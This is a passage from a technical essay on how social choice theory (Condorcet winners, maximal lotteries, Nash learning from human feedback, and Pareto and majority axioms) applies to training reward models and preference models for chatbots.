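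I worry more about sampling error, since a few votes can flip a verdict near one half. Le Caillec and colleagues define a *stability radius* as how far a table of shares can move before the ranking changes, measured by the square root of the summed squared changes. For the four responses, it is 0.02 under majority verdicts, because moving one of a's shares by that much erases a victory, and about 0.039 under raw shares. But verdicts are more stable than averages when majorities are large. Overturning b's victory over d takes a shift of 49 points, and smaller errors in that share have no effect.

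Akash, Gajane and Singh (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits*, repeat the standard argument that the Borda winner is more robust to estimation errors and always exists, whereas one well-known web search dataset has no Condorcet winner. But when preferences can change arbitrarily from round to round, their bounds on *regret*, the total shortfall from choosing inferior options while learning, grow more slowly for a Condorcet winner. Regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds against a Condorcet winner, and with the two-thirds power of that number against the Borda winner. Finding the Borda winner requires learning how each option does against every opponent, while a Condorcet winner can be identified in fewer comparisons. However, the Condorcet guarantee assumes that such a winner exists. When preferences are fixed, the Condorcet bound is also inversely proportional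 to the winner's margins, so a margin of 2 points makes it more than twelve times as large as a margin of 25 points does.

A cautious developer could score close pairs as ties, with half a point to each side, until there are enough labels to separate them. If every pair between 45 and 55 per cent counts as a tie, all three of a's victories become ties. Response c then wins with 2.5 points to a's 1.5.

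## The case for lotteries: transformed shares as payoffs in a game

Averaging transformed shares always finds the Condorcet winner only if the transform is very close to the step transform. Using the transformed shares as payoffs in a two-player game removes this restriction. The first player picks a response a and the second picks a response b, and either may choose at random. The first player receives Ψ(P(a,b)), which the second tries to keep small. A random choice of response is a lottery, and a chatbot that samples its answers already uses one.

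The method returns the first player's best lottery, which is the one with the highest *guarantee*, or lowest expected payoff against any opponent. In the example of four responses with log-odds as payoffs, always playing a guarantees 0, the payoff when both players play a (P(a,a) counts as one half). Any lottery that sometimes plays b, c or d loses on average to an opponent who always plays a. The large payoff for b against d no longer matters, because an opponent who wants to win never plays d.

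### Maximal lotteries

This game appeared in voting theory decades before language models. Fishburn (1984), in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons*, used paired votes to construct a lottery that is socially as preferred as every other lottery, and then drew the winner from it. Write M(a,b) = P(a,b) − P(b,a) for the margin of a over b. A lottery p is *maximal* if, for every lottery q,

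Σ p(a) M(a,b) q(b) ≥ 0, summed over all a and b.

In other words, if we draw one response from p, another from q and a person at random, that person is at least as likely to prefer the response from p as the one from q. In a cycle, no single response has this property, but von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that some lottery does. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) reports that in 1965 Kreweras considered a version based only on majority verdicts, and that economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists later rediscovered the idea. Fishburn allowed any odd function of the margin, which covers raw shares, log-odds and the step function.

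Suppose P(a,b) = P(b,c) = 0.60 and P(c,a) = 0.75. Subtract Ψ(1/2) from every payoff so that an even split pays 0, and let x, y and z be what a earns against b, b against c, and c against a. In a cycle of three, the best lottery plays all three responses and earns exactly 0 against each of them, so

p(c)z = p(b)x, p(a)x = p(c)y, p(b)y = p(a)z.

The probabilities of a, b and c are therefore in the ratio y : z : x.

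| payoff | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| raw shares | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| log-odds | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| majority verdicts | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Each response's probability depends on the comparison between the other two. Response c has the highest average win rate but gets less than a quarter of the probability. Its large win over a makes c tempting to play, which favors b, because b beats c.

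If Ψ is odd, never decreases, and has Ψ(1) > Ψ(1/2), Fishburn's procedure never selects a response y when everyone prefers another response x to it. As with majority labels, x does at least as well as y against every third response, and it does strictly better against y. If a best lottery p gave y positive probability, moving that probability to x would produce a lottery that beats p on average, but no lottery can beat a best lottery on average.

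### Nash learning from human feedback

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) apply this game to chatbots. They replace the reward model with a *preference model*, which takes a prompt and two answers and estimates the share of people who prefer the first. They look for the policy that does best against any other policy, with the untransformed share as the payoff. The method is named after the *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing alone.

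Their payoffs and Fishburn's margins differ only in scale and by a constant (M = 2P − 1), so they have the same solutions, as *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* points out. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves this and extends it to people who have no preference between two answers, by counting each person as half a vote for each answer. If a labelling form forces these people to choose and they do so at random, their recorded choices give the same result, provided that the form also varies which answer comes first.

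The game with log-odds is also close to ordinary reward-based training. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the payoff is r(y) − r(y′). The opponent's choice only subtracts a number that the first player can't influence, so the best strategy is to maximise the reward. The game is still well defined when the model fails and no reward function fits the shares, as long as every share lies strictly between 0 and 1.

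### Which payoffs find the Condorcet winner

Shi and colleagues determine exactly which transforms make the game Condorcet consistent, assuming that no two different responses split people exactly evenly. The condition is

Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t above one half, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below one half.

To see that this is enough, let a be the Condorcet winner. Always playing a guarantees at least Ψ(1/2). Every other response loses to a, so a lottery that sometimes plays one earns less than Ψ(1/2) against an opponent who always plays a. Always playing a is therefore the only best strategy.

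A case with two responses is enough to show that the condition is also necessary. Suppose a beats b with share t. If Ψ(1 − t) were at least Ψ(1/2), always playing b would guarantee at least Ψ(1/2). Always playing a would guarantee at most Ψ(1/2), so a would not be the only solution. If Ψ(t) were below Ψ(1/2), always playing a would guarantee only Ψ(t), and mixing in a little b would guarantee more.

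The condition does not require Ψ to be increasing, so a narrow victory may have a higher payoff than a landslide. A response that loses to the Condorcet winner can't make up for it with large victories over other responses, as it could under averaging, because the opponent can play the Condorcet winner every time.

For the same reason, Shi and colleagues regard the method as robust to errors in a learned preference model. If the model puts every pair on the correct side of one half, and gives one half when it compares an answer with itself, the Condorcet winner still wins, however wrong the estimated sizes of the majorities are. A model is most likely to get the side wrong on close pairs. In the four-response example, suppose it estimates P(a,b) as 0.49 instead of 0.52. This creates a cycle in which b beats a, c beats b and a beats c. With majority verdicts, a gets a third of the probability.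 With raw shares or log-odds, it still gets about 77 per cent, because the other two majorities in the cycle are larger than the mistaken one.

### The Smith set

When there is no Condorcet winner, we can still require the lottery to avoid responses that clearly lose. The *Smith set* is the smallest non-empty set of responses in which every member beats every response outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, the set contains only that response. Otherwise, with no ties, it contains at least three responses whose majorities form a cycle. *Smith consistency* requires every solution of the game to put all its probability on the Smith set.

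Shi and colleagues prove that if Ψ is continuous at one half, the game is Smith consistent if and only if

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below one half.

The equation requires Ψ to be odd about one half, up to an added constant. A victory must then raise the payoff by exactly as much as the corresponding defeat lowers it. Raw shares and log-odds both satisfy the equation.

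The sufficiency proof starts by shifting Ψ so that Ψ(1/2) = 0. Any strategy played against itself then earns 0, because each payoff Ψ(P(a,b)) cancels with Ψ(P(b,a)). Either player can therefore break even by copying the other, so the best lottery must guarantee 0. Suppose that lottery sometimes plays a response outside the Smith set. If it never plays a member, an opponent who always plays one wins on average. If it sometimes plays members, the opponent can copy only that part of the lottery, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1. The members then break even on average against the opponent, while the outsiders lose to every response the opponent plays. In both cases the lottery earns less than 0 on average, so it cannot be the best one.

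The equation can fail in two directions. A defeat may lower a response's payoff by more than a victory raises it, as with Ψ(p) = min(p, 1/2), which passes the Condorcet condition. Take the Condorcet cycle with shares of two thirds, and add a response d that loses to each of a, b and c by 49 to 51. Against an opponent who picks a, b and c equally often, each of those three earns an average of (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3, or about 0.44, while d earns 0.49. Always playing d also guarantees 0.49, so the game's solution is d, the one response that loses to all the others. Shi and colleagues use a game of this form to show that, for continuous Ψ, Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) must be at least 2Ψ(1/2) for the solution to be a mixture whenever there is no Condorcet winner.

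Victories may instead add more to the payoff than defeats subtract. Suppose the payoff is 0 for an even split, minus the share's distance from one half for a defeat, and twice that distance for a victory. Take two Condorcet cycles of three responses each, with shares of two thirds inside each cycle, where every response in the upper cycle beats every response in the lower one by 51 to 49. The first player now gains on average when both players choose from the same cycle, so the opponent tries to avoid this. In the solution, the first player puts about 35 per cent of the probability on the lower cycle, which is outside the Smith set.

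Both examples need a narrow victory to have almost the same payoff as a tie, which continuity guarantees. The step transform jumps at one half, and Shi and colleagues show that it is Smith consistent for any payoffs with defeat < tie < victory, even if they aren't evenly spaced. An outsider gets the lowest possible payoff against every member of the Smith set, and a member gets the highest possible payoff against every outsider. Replacing an outsider with a member therefore never lowers the payoff, and raises it if the opponent sometimes plays that member.

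A neural network's preference estimates need not satisfy the equation. Shi and colleagues warn that several existing preference models, including one used for Nash learning, don't guarantee that the probabilities for the two orders of a pair add up to 1, although Munos and colleagues assume this in their theory. If a model always adds five percentage points to whichever answer comes first, even when it compares an answer with itself, the bias is harmless because it only adds a constant to every payoff. But suppose it adds five points to close pairs and only two to pairs split two to one. In the example with d, each response in the cycle then earns an average of 0.53 against an even mixture of a, b and c, while d earns 0.54, so d wins again. A developer can prevent this by running the model on both orders and averaging P(a,b) with 1 − P(b,a), which doubles the computation.

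### Why raw shares: merging groups

Raw shares, log-odds and the step all satisfy both majority conditions, so a developer needs another reason to choose among them. Brandl and colleagues offer one, reinforcement applied to lotteries, which they call *population-consistency*.

Raw shares satisfy it. If p is maximal for both groups, it earns at least 0 against every response in each group's table of margins. The merged margins are a weighted average of the two tables, so p earns at least 0 there too. After a curved transform, the merged table need not be a weighted average of the two groups' tables. This step fails in the following example, where the two groups are equally large.

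| | P(a,b) | P(b,c) | P(c,a) | lottery from verdicts | lottery from raw shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| group 1 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.55 | one third each | 0.26, 0.11, 0.64 |
| group 2 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.20 | one third each | 0.22, 0.67, 0.11 |
| merged | 0.625 | 0.51 | 0.375 | a | a |

The groups' majorities form cycles in opposite directions, so majority verdicts alone give both groups the same lottery, with equal probability on all three responses. After merging, 62.5 per cent prefer a to b and the same percentage prefer a to c, so a wins outright, which violates reinforcement. Raw shares also select a after merging, but they don't violate reinforcement because they give the two groups different lotteries before merging.

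Log-odds also violate reinforcement, though often only slightly. Suppose one group has shares of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.692 for the same three comparisons, and another group of the same size has shares of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.401. Each group's log-odds lottery gives b very close to 50 per cent and the other two options very close to 25 per cent each, but the lottery for the merged group gives b 48 per cent.

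The earlier argument that every Condorcet-consistent rule violates reinforcement does not apply here, because it relied on treating a balanced cycle as a tie that included *a*. The maximal lottery for that cycle is the even mixture of all three responses, while the other group chooses *a* alone, so the two groups have no outcome in common.

The other main axiom, *composition-consistency*, concerns near-duplicates. It applies to a *component*, which is a set of alternatives that every person ranks next to each other. The component as a whole must get the probability that one representative would get in its place, and its members must divide that probability as they would if they were the only alternatives. In the cycle above, if we replace b with three versions of b whose shares against each other form the same cycle, together they still get 0.56 of the probability, divided in the proportions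 0.22, 0.56 and 0.22. Submitting more versions of b therefore wouldn't change the probabilities of a and c, whereas submitting copies of d could change the winner under average win rates.

Brandl and colleagues prove that maximal lotteries on raw margins are the only rule that satisfies both axioms, given mild conditions such as continuity. No rule that returns a plain set of winners can satisfy both. *Random dictatorship*, which picks a person at random and returns their favourite, fails composition-consistency. Suppose 50 people rank a first, then b′, then b, while 50 others rank b first, then b′, then a. Random dictatorship never returns b′, although people divide evenly between b and b′. Games with other odd transforms satisfy composition-consistency, because members of a component earn identical payoffs against everything outside it. Among these games, reinforcement alone therefore singles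 out raw margins, as it does for averages in Young's theorem.

The theorem depends on an unlimited supply of possible alternatives. With only three, the game still satisfies reinforcement if we cube the margins, because the lottery fixes the ratios of the cubes and hence of the margins, but with four it fails. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, extend the theorem to electorates with finitely many voters and weaken some of its conditions. They also show that if the number of possible alternatives is fixed, other rules satisfy both axioms in their setting, although these rules can return only lotteries that are approximately maximal. Reinforcement here is weaker than Young's version, because it lets the merged group choose other outcomes as well. If one group's preferences are the exact reverse of another's, every margin in the merged group is zero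 and every lottery is maximal. But such ties are rare, and the lottery is always unique if the number of voters is odd and each has a strict ranking.

Raw shares also have the practical advantage that each comparison gives an unbiased estimate of the payoff, because a single labeller's verdict, recorded as 1 or 0, equals P(a,b) on average. With log-odds or the step, the developer has to estimate the share before transforming it.

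### From the game to a trained model

For a short list of alternatives, a computer can find the maximal lottery quickly by linear programming. A chatbot's possible answers are far too numerous to list, so Munos and colleagues approach the solution by repeated training. They also add the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model, charged to both players. This game has exactly one equilibrium. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, first blends the current policy with the reference by taking a weighted geometric mean of their probabilities. It then updates the policy by

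π_next(y) ∝ m(y) · exp(η · P(y,m)),

where m is the blend, P(y,m) is the win rate of y against answers drawn from m, and η is a step size. Simpler methods often only converge on average, so a developer has to store many past versions of the model and mix them. With Nash-MD the latest version converges, and its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the equilibrium after T steps is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)), where τ is the weight of the penalty. This bound applies to an idealised policy with a separate adjustable probability for each answer.

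The penalty changes which response wins. At the equilibrium,

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y,π)/τ),

which is the formula for identity preference optimisation with the policy itself as the opponent. If τ is large, π stays close to the reference, and with a uniform reference the most probable response is then the Borda winner. In the four-response example with τ = 0.1, c gets about 40 per cent of the probability and a, the Condorcet winner, about 36. At τ = 0.01, a gets about 83 per cent. The theorems of Shi and colleagues concern the game without a penalty, so they don't protect a when the penalty is heavy. A light penalty has its own cost, since bringing the Nash-MD bound down to 0.1 takes 80 steps at τ = 1 and 800,000 at τ = 0.01.

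Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the unpenalised prediction by training copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 simulated comparisons. Two fifths of the simulated people preferred red, then green, then blue, and three fifths preferred blue, then red, then green. Reward-based training produced red almost every time, as the Borda score predicts, and a self-play method from the Nash family produced blue. When they removed green from the choices, reward-based training switched to blue. When the preferences formed a balanced cycle, the self-play model named each colour about a third of the time, while the reward-trained model settled on one arbitrary colour.

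They conclude that the lottery satisfies *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, meaning that a third option should not affect the choice between two others. However, they tested only a population with a Condorcet winner. In the cycle with shares of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.75, b gets more than twice the probability of a, but removing c gives a all of the probability. The lottery does satisfy a weaker property that Brandl and colleagues describe, which is that removing alternatives with zero probability leaves the lottery unchanged.

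Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise text and used a larger model, PaLM 2 Large, to judge the summaries. The best Nash-MD model won about 60 per cent of its comparisons with a reward-trained baseline. Plain self-play, in which the model competes against its current self, won 49 per cent, and a model trained only to beat the initial model won 15 per cent. Even against the initial model, that last model had the lowest win rate, at 94 per cent compared with 96 to 99 for the others. Differences in training, or between the preference model and the judge, must therefore explain part of the results. Munos and colleagues don't claim that their method is superior, because the two approaches rely on different learned models.

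### Chance, perverse responses and cost

Many people would object to deciding an election by lot. Brandl and colleagues accept this objection for high-stakes political elections but think lotteries suit small, frequent decisions, such as where a group of colleagues has lunch. They also point out that a maximal lottery leaves the outcome to chance only when there is no Condorcet winner. In simulations with up to 30 alternatives, it gave positive probability to fewer than four on average. In one simulation with 15 voters, a Condorcet winner existed 98 per cent of the time with three alternatives but 59 per cent of the time with 50. A chatbot has far more than 50 possible answers to choose from.

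Chatbots already sample their answers, so their users are used to some variation. Variation is reasonable when people ask for a poem, but people who ask about the safe dose of a medicine should all get the same answer, even if labellers' majority preferences form a cycle.

A response that 51 per cent of people prefer to every other response gets all the probability in the mixture, although Munos and colleagues present the mixture as a better reflection of diverse preferences. The probabilities also aren't proportions of support, and Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth transform can make them match those proportions in general.

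An answer's probability in the lottery can also fall when it gains votes. Suppose that in the cycle above another five people in a hundred come to prefer c to a, raising that share from 0.75 to 0.80, and nothing else changes. With raw shares, c's probability falls from 0.22 to 0.20, and b's rises to 0.60. Because c now beats a by more, players have more reason to choose c, and so more reason to choose b, which beats c. This violates monotonicity as *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* defines it for random policies. I think this is a more serious objection than randomness itself, because it gives some labellers a reason to vote against the answer they prefer. But Brandl and colleagues report that nobody can gain by misreporting when there is a Condorcet winner.

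Comparing 100 answers to one prompt takes 100 evaluations with a reward model but 4,950 with a preference model, or twice that to cover both orders. But a preference model can represent cycles, and if it is flexible enough and has enough data, its estimate for a pair doesn't depend on which other answers were in the training data. Maura-Rivero and colleagues identify estimating P(a,b) as a central difficulty, because an answer that suits a comedy show may not suit a workplace, and labellers see only the prompt.

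Leaderboards avoid the training problem because they have a finite list of models and a table of results. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) proposes maximal lotteries for comparing AI agents and lists Condorcet consistency, reinforcement and resistance to clones among their advantages. But a leaderboard needs a full ranking, and in the four-response example the lottery gives b, c and d zero probability, so it doesn't rank them against each other. One remedy is to repeatedly remove the winner and solve the game again, which gives the ranking a, c, b, d in this example. Whenever all the majority verdicts fit one ranking, this procedure returns that ranking, as pairwise majority consistency requires.

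## Whether agreement among people survives in a limited reward model

In the examples so far, each alternative's score could change without affecting the others. But a reward model computes scores from the prompt and the response, so raising one response's score also changes the scores of similar responses. The proof that likelihood fits preserve agreement among people swaps the scores of two items and leaves the others unchanged, which a reward model may not be able to do.

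### Linear social choice

Ge and colleagues study the simplest kind of limited model. Each response c has a list of d numbers, its *feature vector* x_c, and its reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(c) = ⟨θ, x_c⟩ = θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d.

Training chooses the weights θ. Many reward models have this form in their last layer, which takes as input a vector that a language model has computed from the text. If developers train only that layer, the whole model is linear in fixed features. Ge and colleagues assume that each person's ranking also comes from some vector of weights. In *linear social choice*, a method takes these rankings and must return a *feasible* ranking, meaning one that some θ produces.

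A linear reward often cannot produce most of the possible rankings. With a single feature, it can only rank responses in increasing or decreasing order of that feature, so only two of the six rankings of three responses are feasible. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that with d features, every ranking is feasible when there are at most d + 1 responses and their features are in general position. A model with 768 features can therefore rank up to 769 such responses in any order, but training sets are usually much larger.

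### Everyone prefers c′, and the fit prefers c

Ge and colleagues consider methods that choose θ to minimise the sum of ℓ(r(loser) − r(winner)) over all comparisons. They prove that every such method violates both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency if the loss ℓ meets two conditions. First, ℓ must take some value below ℓ(0), so that separating two responses can lower the loss. Second, ℓ must be either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex. The Bradley–Terry and probit losses meet both conditions, and so does the squared loss of identity preference optimisation, which uses raw shares. The theorem holds even if each person supplies a complete ranking, so uneven data do not explain the violations.

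This example adapts their construction. Three responses have features a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0), and each has a near-copy: a′ = (1.9, 1), b′ = (0.9, 1) and c′ = (−0.1, 0.1). Three of four people have weights (1, 2) and rank the responses a, a′, b, b′, c′, c. The fourth has weights (−1, 0) and ranks them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. All four prefer c′ to c, but the fourth disagrees with the other three about every other pair.

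A Bradley–Terry fit gives θ ≈ (0.68, 0.15). The reward of c is 0 and that of c′ is about −0.05, so the fit reverses the only unanimous verdict. It ranks the other 14 pairs as the majority does. This one mistake also violates pairwise majority consistency, because the larger group's ranking is feasible and agrees with every majority. (Ge and colleagues give their larger group the weights (1, 1), which would put c′ below c in their layout. Nasipuri and colleagues mention an incorrect parameter value in the proof, presumably this one, and say that a correction saves the theorem.)

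With free scores, the fit would match each response's predicted wins to its observed wins. Setting the derivatives to zero for a linear reward gives only

Σ_c (observed wins of c − predicted wins of c) × x_c = 0,

which is one equation per feature. In the example, two equations have to do the work of five. The same derivative shows how much influence each comparison has. A comparison between a and b pulls θ by

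(P(a,b) − predicted share) × (x_a − x_b),

so the pull can never be longer than the difference between the two feature vectors. That difference has length 0.14 for c′ and c, and 2.24 for a and c. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, writes out what happens as the copies move onto the originals. The loss becomes four times the loss for a, b and c alone, plus a constant, and the unanimous comparison drops out completely.

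### A limited budget

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, by Hollender and Kraiczy, shows that a similar reversal can happen with only one person. The person has weights (ε, 1), with ε between 0 and 1, and the responses are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−δ, δ), where δ is small. The learned θ must have length 1.

With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the person's own rewards are 0.5 for a, 0.05 for c and 0 for b, so their ranking is a, c, b. The Bradley–Terry fit is θ ≈ (0.998, 0.055), which gives c a reward of about −0.09 and ranks it below b. The fit reverses the order of b and c even though all the training data came from this one person and the reward model could have reproduced their ranking exactly.

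Hollender and Kraiczy compare the length of θ to a budget. Ranking c above b would require θ₂ > θ₁. That would cut a's lead over b from almost 1 to at most 0.71, and a's lead over c by even more, while c would gain only about 0.09 on b. Most of the budget therefore goes to long feature differences and to directions that occur often in the data. If θ could be any length, the problem would disappear, because a long enough θ in the person's own direction brings all three losses close to zero.

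In the six-response example, θ has no explicit limit, but disagreement among people has the same effect as one. When 75 per cent of people prefer a to b, the score gap that minimizes the loss for that pair alone is log 3, or about 1.10, and a larger gap raises the loss. The disputed comparisons keep the length of θ to 0.70, so fitting the unanimous comparison better would mean fitting them worse. A penalty on large weights limits θ explicitly. The small penalty on squared scores that Siththaranjan and colleagues use doesn't change the ranking when each response can take any score, but a limit on the weights of a linear model can.

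### More flexible reward models

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that both axioms are still violated when the reward function is a polynomial of any fixed degree rather than linear, for every loss that is strictly convex, bounded below and increasing at zero. In their construction, two thirds of people care only about the first feature and the rest care only about the second. They interpret these "people" as written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, that an AI judge applies one at a time. Pareto optimality matters more in that setting because three principles all agree on a pair far more often than a thousand labellers do.

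For polynomials of degree k, the construction uses k(k + 1) + 2 responses, which is 4 for linear rewards and 8 for quadratic ones. Everyone prefers the response at (δ, δ) to the one at (0, 0). The other responses are arranged so that the best polynomial is close to −x − y, which falls when either feature rises. The response at (δ, δ) therefore gets a lower reward than the one at (0, 0), even though it is slightly more helpful and slightly more harmless.

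To build the arrangement, we treat the two special responses as one and find the best free scores for all the responses, with the merged pair at zero. We then place each remaining response at a point where −x − y equals its best score. The points lie on k parallel lines that avoid the origin, with k + 1 points on each. If another polynomial of degree k gave the same scores, its difference from −x − y would be zero at every point. A polynomial of degree k with k + 1 zeros on a line is zero along the whole line, so the difference would be zero on all k lines and would equal a constant times the product of the lines' equations. But it must also be zero at the origin, which is on none of the lines, so the constant is zero. The best fit is therefore unique, and moving the two special responses a tiny distance apart barely changes it.

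They prove a similar result about Pareto optimality for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least 2, provided the weights have a suitable finite limit. The number of responses in the construction grows with the cube of the width.

A flexible enough model would remove the violation in any one of these datasets by giving each response its own score. The theorems show that for each model size, some larger dataset still produces a violation. They don't show how common such datasets are, and these were carefully constructed. The theorems also assume fixed features, while developers often train the whole network. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that deeper networks and transformers of fixed size have the same weakness, but nobody has proved it.

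### Comparing in every direction

Another remedy is to keep the linear reward and change the comparisons. When people's preferences are linear, only the difference between two feature vectors matters. Its direction determines who prefers which response, and its length determines how strongly the comparison can influence the fit. Hollender and Kraiczy use this to extend Pareto optimality to pairs outside the training data. If everyone prefers to move in some direction, the reward must rise in that direction. When such directions exist, this is equivalent to requiring that θ be a weighted sum of the people's weight vectors with nonnegative coefficients. In the six-response example, the fitted θ needs a coefficient of about −0.61 on the fourth person's vector, so the fit partly reverses that person's preferences.

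They prove that Pareto optimality holds, in this extended sense, when comparisons cover all directions uniformly and all have the same length. The loss must be convex, non-decreasing, bounded below and increasing at zero, and at least two people must have different directions. By symmetry, each person's loss then depends only on the length of θ and its angle to that person's vector, and it falls as the angle shrinks. Suppose everyone likes direction x but the reward falls along it. Adding a suitable amount of x to θ shortens it and moves it towards everyone's vector. Stretching it back to its old length then gives a θ with a lower loss for every person, so the old one cannot have been the best.

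Both conditions matter. If directions are uniform but lengths vary with direction, as the radius of an ellipse does, a Bradley–Terry fit can still violate Pareto optimality. Lengths can vary randomly, within limits, as long as their distribution is the same in every direction.

Pairwise majority consistency fails even with uniform directions and equal lengths. Suppose two people have weights (1, 0) and one has (0, 1). To agree with the majority in every direction, θ must point exactly along (1, 0). But turning θ by a small angle towards (0, 1) reduces the third person's loss in proportion to the angle, and raises the other two people's losses only in proportion to its square. The fitted θ therefore always points slightly away from (1, 0). Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that the axiom is desirable here, because it would make θ jump from one group's direction to the other's as a group's share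 passed one half, and they think a compromise may be better. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* credits their paper with showing that a suitable reweighting can enforce both axioms, but the revised text does not prove that much.

Developers can give all comparisons equal length by rescaling each feature difference before computing the loss. Uniform directions are much harder to get, because no realistic dataset covers every direction when there are hundreds of features. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons would be enough. Rescaling also gives a pair of nearly identical answers as much influence as a pair of very different ones, and labellers probably make more mistakes on the nearly identical pair.

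### Enforcing agreement directly

Ge and colleagues also study fits whose loss penalises only disagreement with the majority on each pair. These fits satisfy pairwise majority consistency for essentially any non-decreasing loss. But they prove that no linear method that uses only majority verdicts can satisfy Pareto optimality.

An example with five responses shows why. Let a, b, c and d have the features (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), so a linear reward can give them any scores, and let a fifth response, o, have the average of these four feature vectors. The reward of o is then the average of the rewards of the other four, so o can never come first. Suppose one person ranks a first, another b and a third c, and each ranks o second and the rest in alphabetical order. All three rankings are feasible, a two-thirds majority prefers o to each of a, b and c, and everyone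 prefers o to d.

We can make three more versions of this example, in which everyone prefers o to a, to b and to c respectively, and the remaining responses are the three favourites. The majority ranking is o, a, b, c, d in all four versions, so a method that uses only majority verdicts returns the same ranking each time. It can't put o first, so it must rank some other response above o, and in one of the four versions everyone prefers o to that response.

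To avoid this, Ge and colleagues propose *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*. The method fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it places the remaining response with the highest Copeland score, skipping any response that would leave no θ consistent with both the ranking so far and every unanimous preference. When everyone prefers o to d, it returns a, o, b, c, d. When everyone prefers o to a, it returns b, o, a, c, d. The method satisfies Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. It also puts a response first if most people rank it first, and the top response stays first if somebody moves it up in their ranking. Checking whether a suitable θ exists takes one linear program, and ranking m responses takes at most about m² of these checks.

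The method violates *ranking separability*, which applies reinforcement to whole rankings by requiring that if two groups each get the same ranking, the merged group gets it too. The Kemeny rule, restricted to feasible rankings, satisfies ranking separability but violates Pareto optimality, and it loses ranking separability if we impose Pareto optimality on it. The method also leaves θ undetermined, because it returns a ranking that many values of θ usually produce. These values may differ in how they rank new responses and space the scores, and the theorem provides no basis for choosing among them. Ge and colleagues present their results as a way to examine training methods and do not claim that their rule would outperform those methods.

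The method also assumes that each person's ranking is feasible. If everyone preferred o to all four other responses, no θ could satisfy all the unanimous preferences, and the method could not fill even first place.

### Measuring the shortfall

Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption. They give each response a correction ε_c, which they call *slack*, so that its reward is ⟨θ, x_c⟩ + ε_c. They then use a single linear program to minimize the total of |ε_c|, requiring every unanimous or majority verdict to hold by at least some margin η and each weight in θ to lie between −1 and 1. If the majorities contain cycles, they first remove enough majority verdicts to break the cycles, but no unanimous ones. The corrected reward always satisfies Pareto optimality, pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency.

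In the five-response example, a linear reward can give a, b, c and d the values 1.5η, 0.5η, −0.5η and −1.5η, which puts o at 0. Adding 2.5η to o produces the majority ranking. The total slack for m responses never needs to exceed ⌊m²/4⌋η, because we can always set θ to zero and space the corrections η apart around the middle response.

The amount of slack depends on the margin, which the developer chooses. When the margin is small, halving it roughly halves any slack. Slack above zero doesn't prove that a linear reward is impossible, since the margin may be too large for the features. Nasipuri and colleagues give an exact test. No linear reward can respect all the required verdicts if and only if some weighted sum of the feature differences, winner minus loser, equals zero, where the weights are non-negative and not all zero. For o, the differences x_o − x_a, x_o − x_b, x_o − x_c and x_o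 − x_d add up to zero, so no θ can have a positive inner product with all four.

Slack corrections exist only for responses in the dataset, so a developer can't use them to score a new response. The θ that needs the least slack can also rank responses poorly by itself. In one of their examples, four responses have a single feature with values −3, −2, −1 and 60. The θ with the least slack reverses four of one person's six preferences, while a θ with the opposite sign would reverse only two. A second linear program therefore adds a penalty for each verdict that θ alone gets wrong.

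They tested this on rankings from the Habermas Machine, a project in which groups of five people ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. With 500 questions and 768 features, a linear Bradley–Terry fit reversed 2.24 per cent of unanimous verdicts and 22.71 per cent of other majority verdicts. The new penalised method reversed 0.44 and 1.72 per cent. So Pareto violations occur outside constructed examples, though not often, and a different θ would have avoided most of them. The comparison favours the penalised method because it trains on almost exactly what the test counts, while a Bradley–Terry fit gives little weight to a majority of three to two. The figures also appear to cover only the comparisons used for fitting, so they don't show which θ ranks new statements better.

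### Better features and more cycles

Richer features make more rankings feasible, but *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* argues that they also have a cost. It considers rewards of the form g(φ(y)), where the *embedding* φ turns a response into features and g can be any function. Two responses with the same features must get the same reward. Write p for the true share on a pair, p_φ for its average over all pairs that φ can't tell apart, and q for the share that the reward predicts. The expected loss, above the lowest that any prediction could achieve, is then exactly

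E[KL(p ‖ p_φ)] + E[KL(p_φ ‖ q)].

The first term, the *embedding loss*, measures what the model loses by merging different responses. The second, the *agreement cost*, measures how badly a single set of scores fits the shares that remain visible.

The paper illustrates this with a Condorcet cycle of three responses with shares of two thirds and features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If φ keeps only the first number, the first and third responses look identical, so the model predicts an even split between them where the true share is one third. If φ keeps both numbers, it distinguishes all three responses, but no scores can fit the cycle because the log-odds around it add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08, instead of zero.

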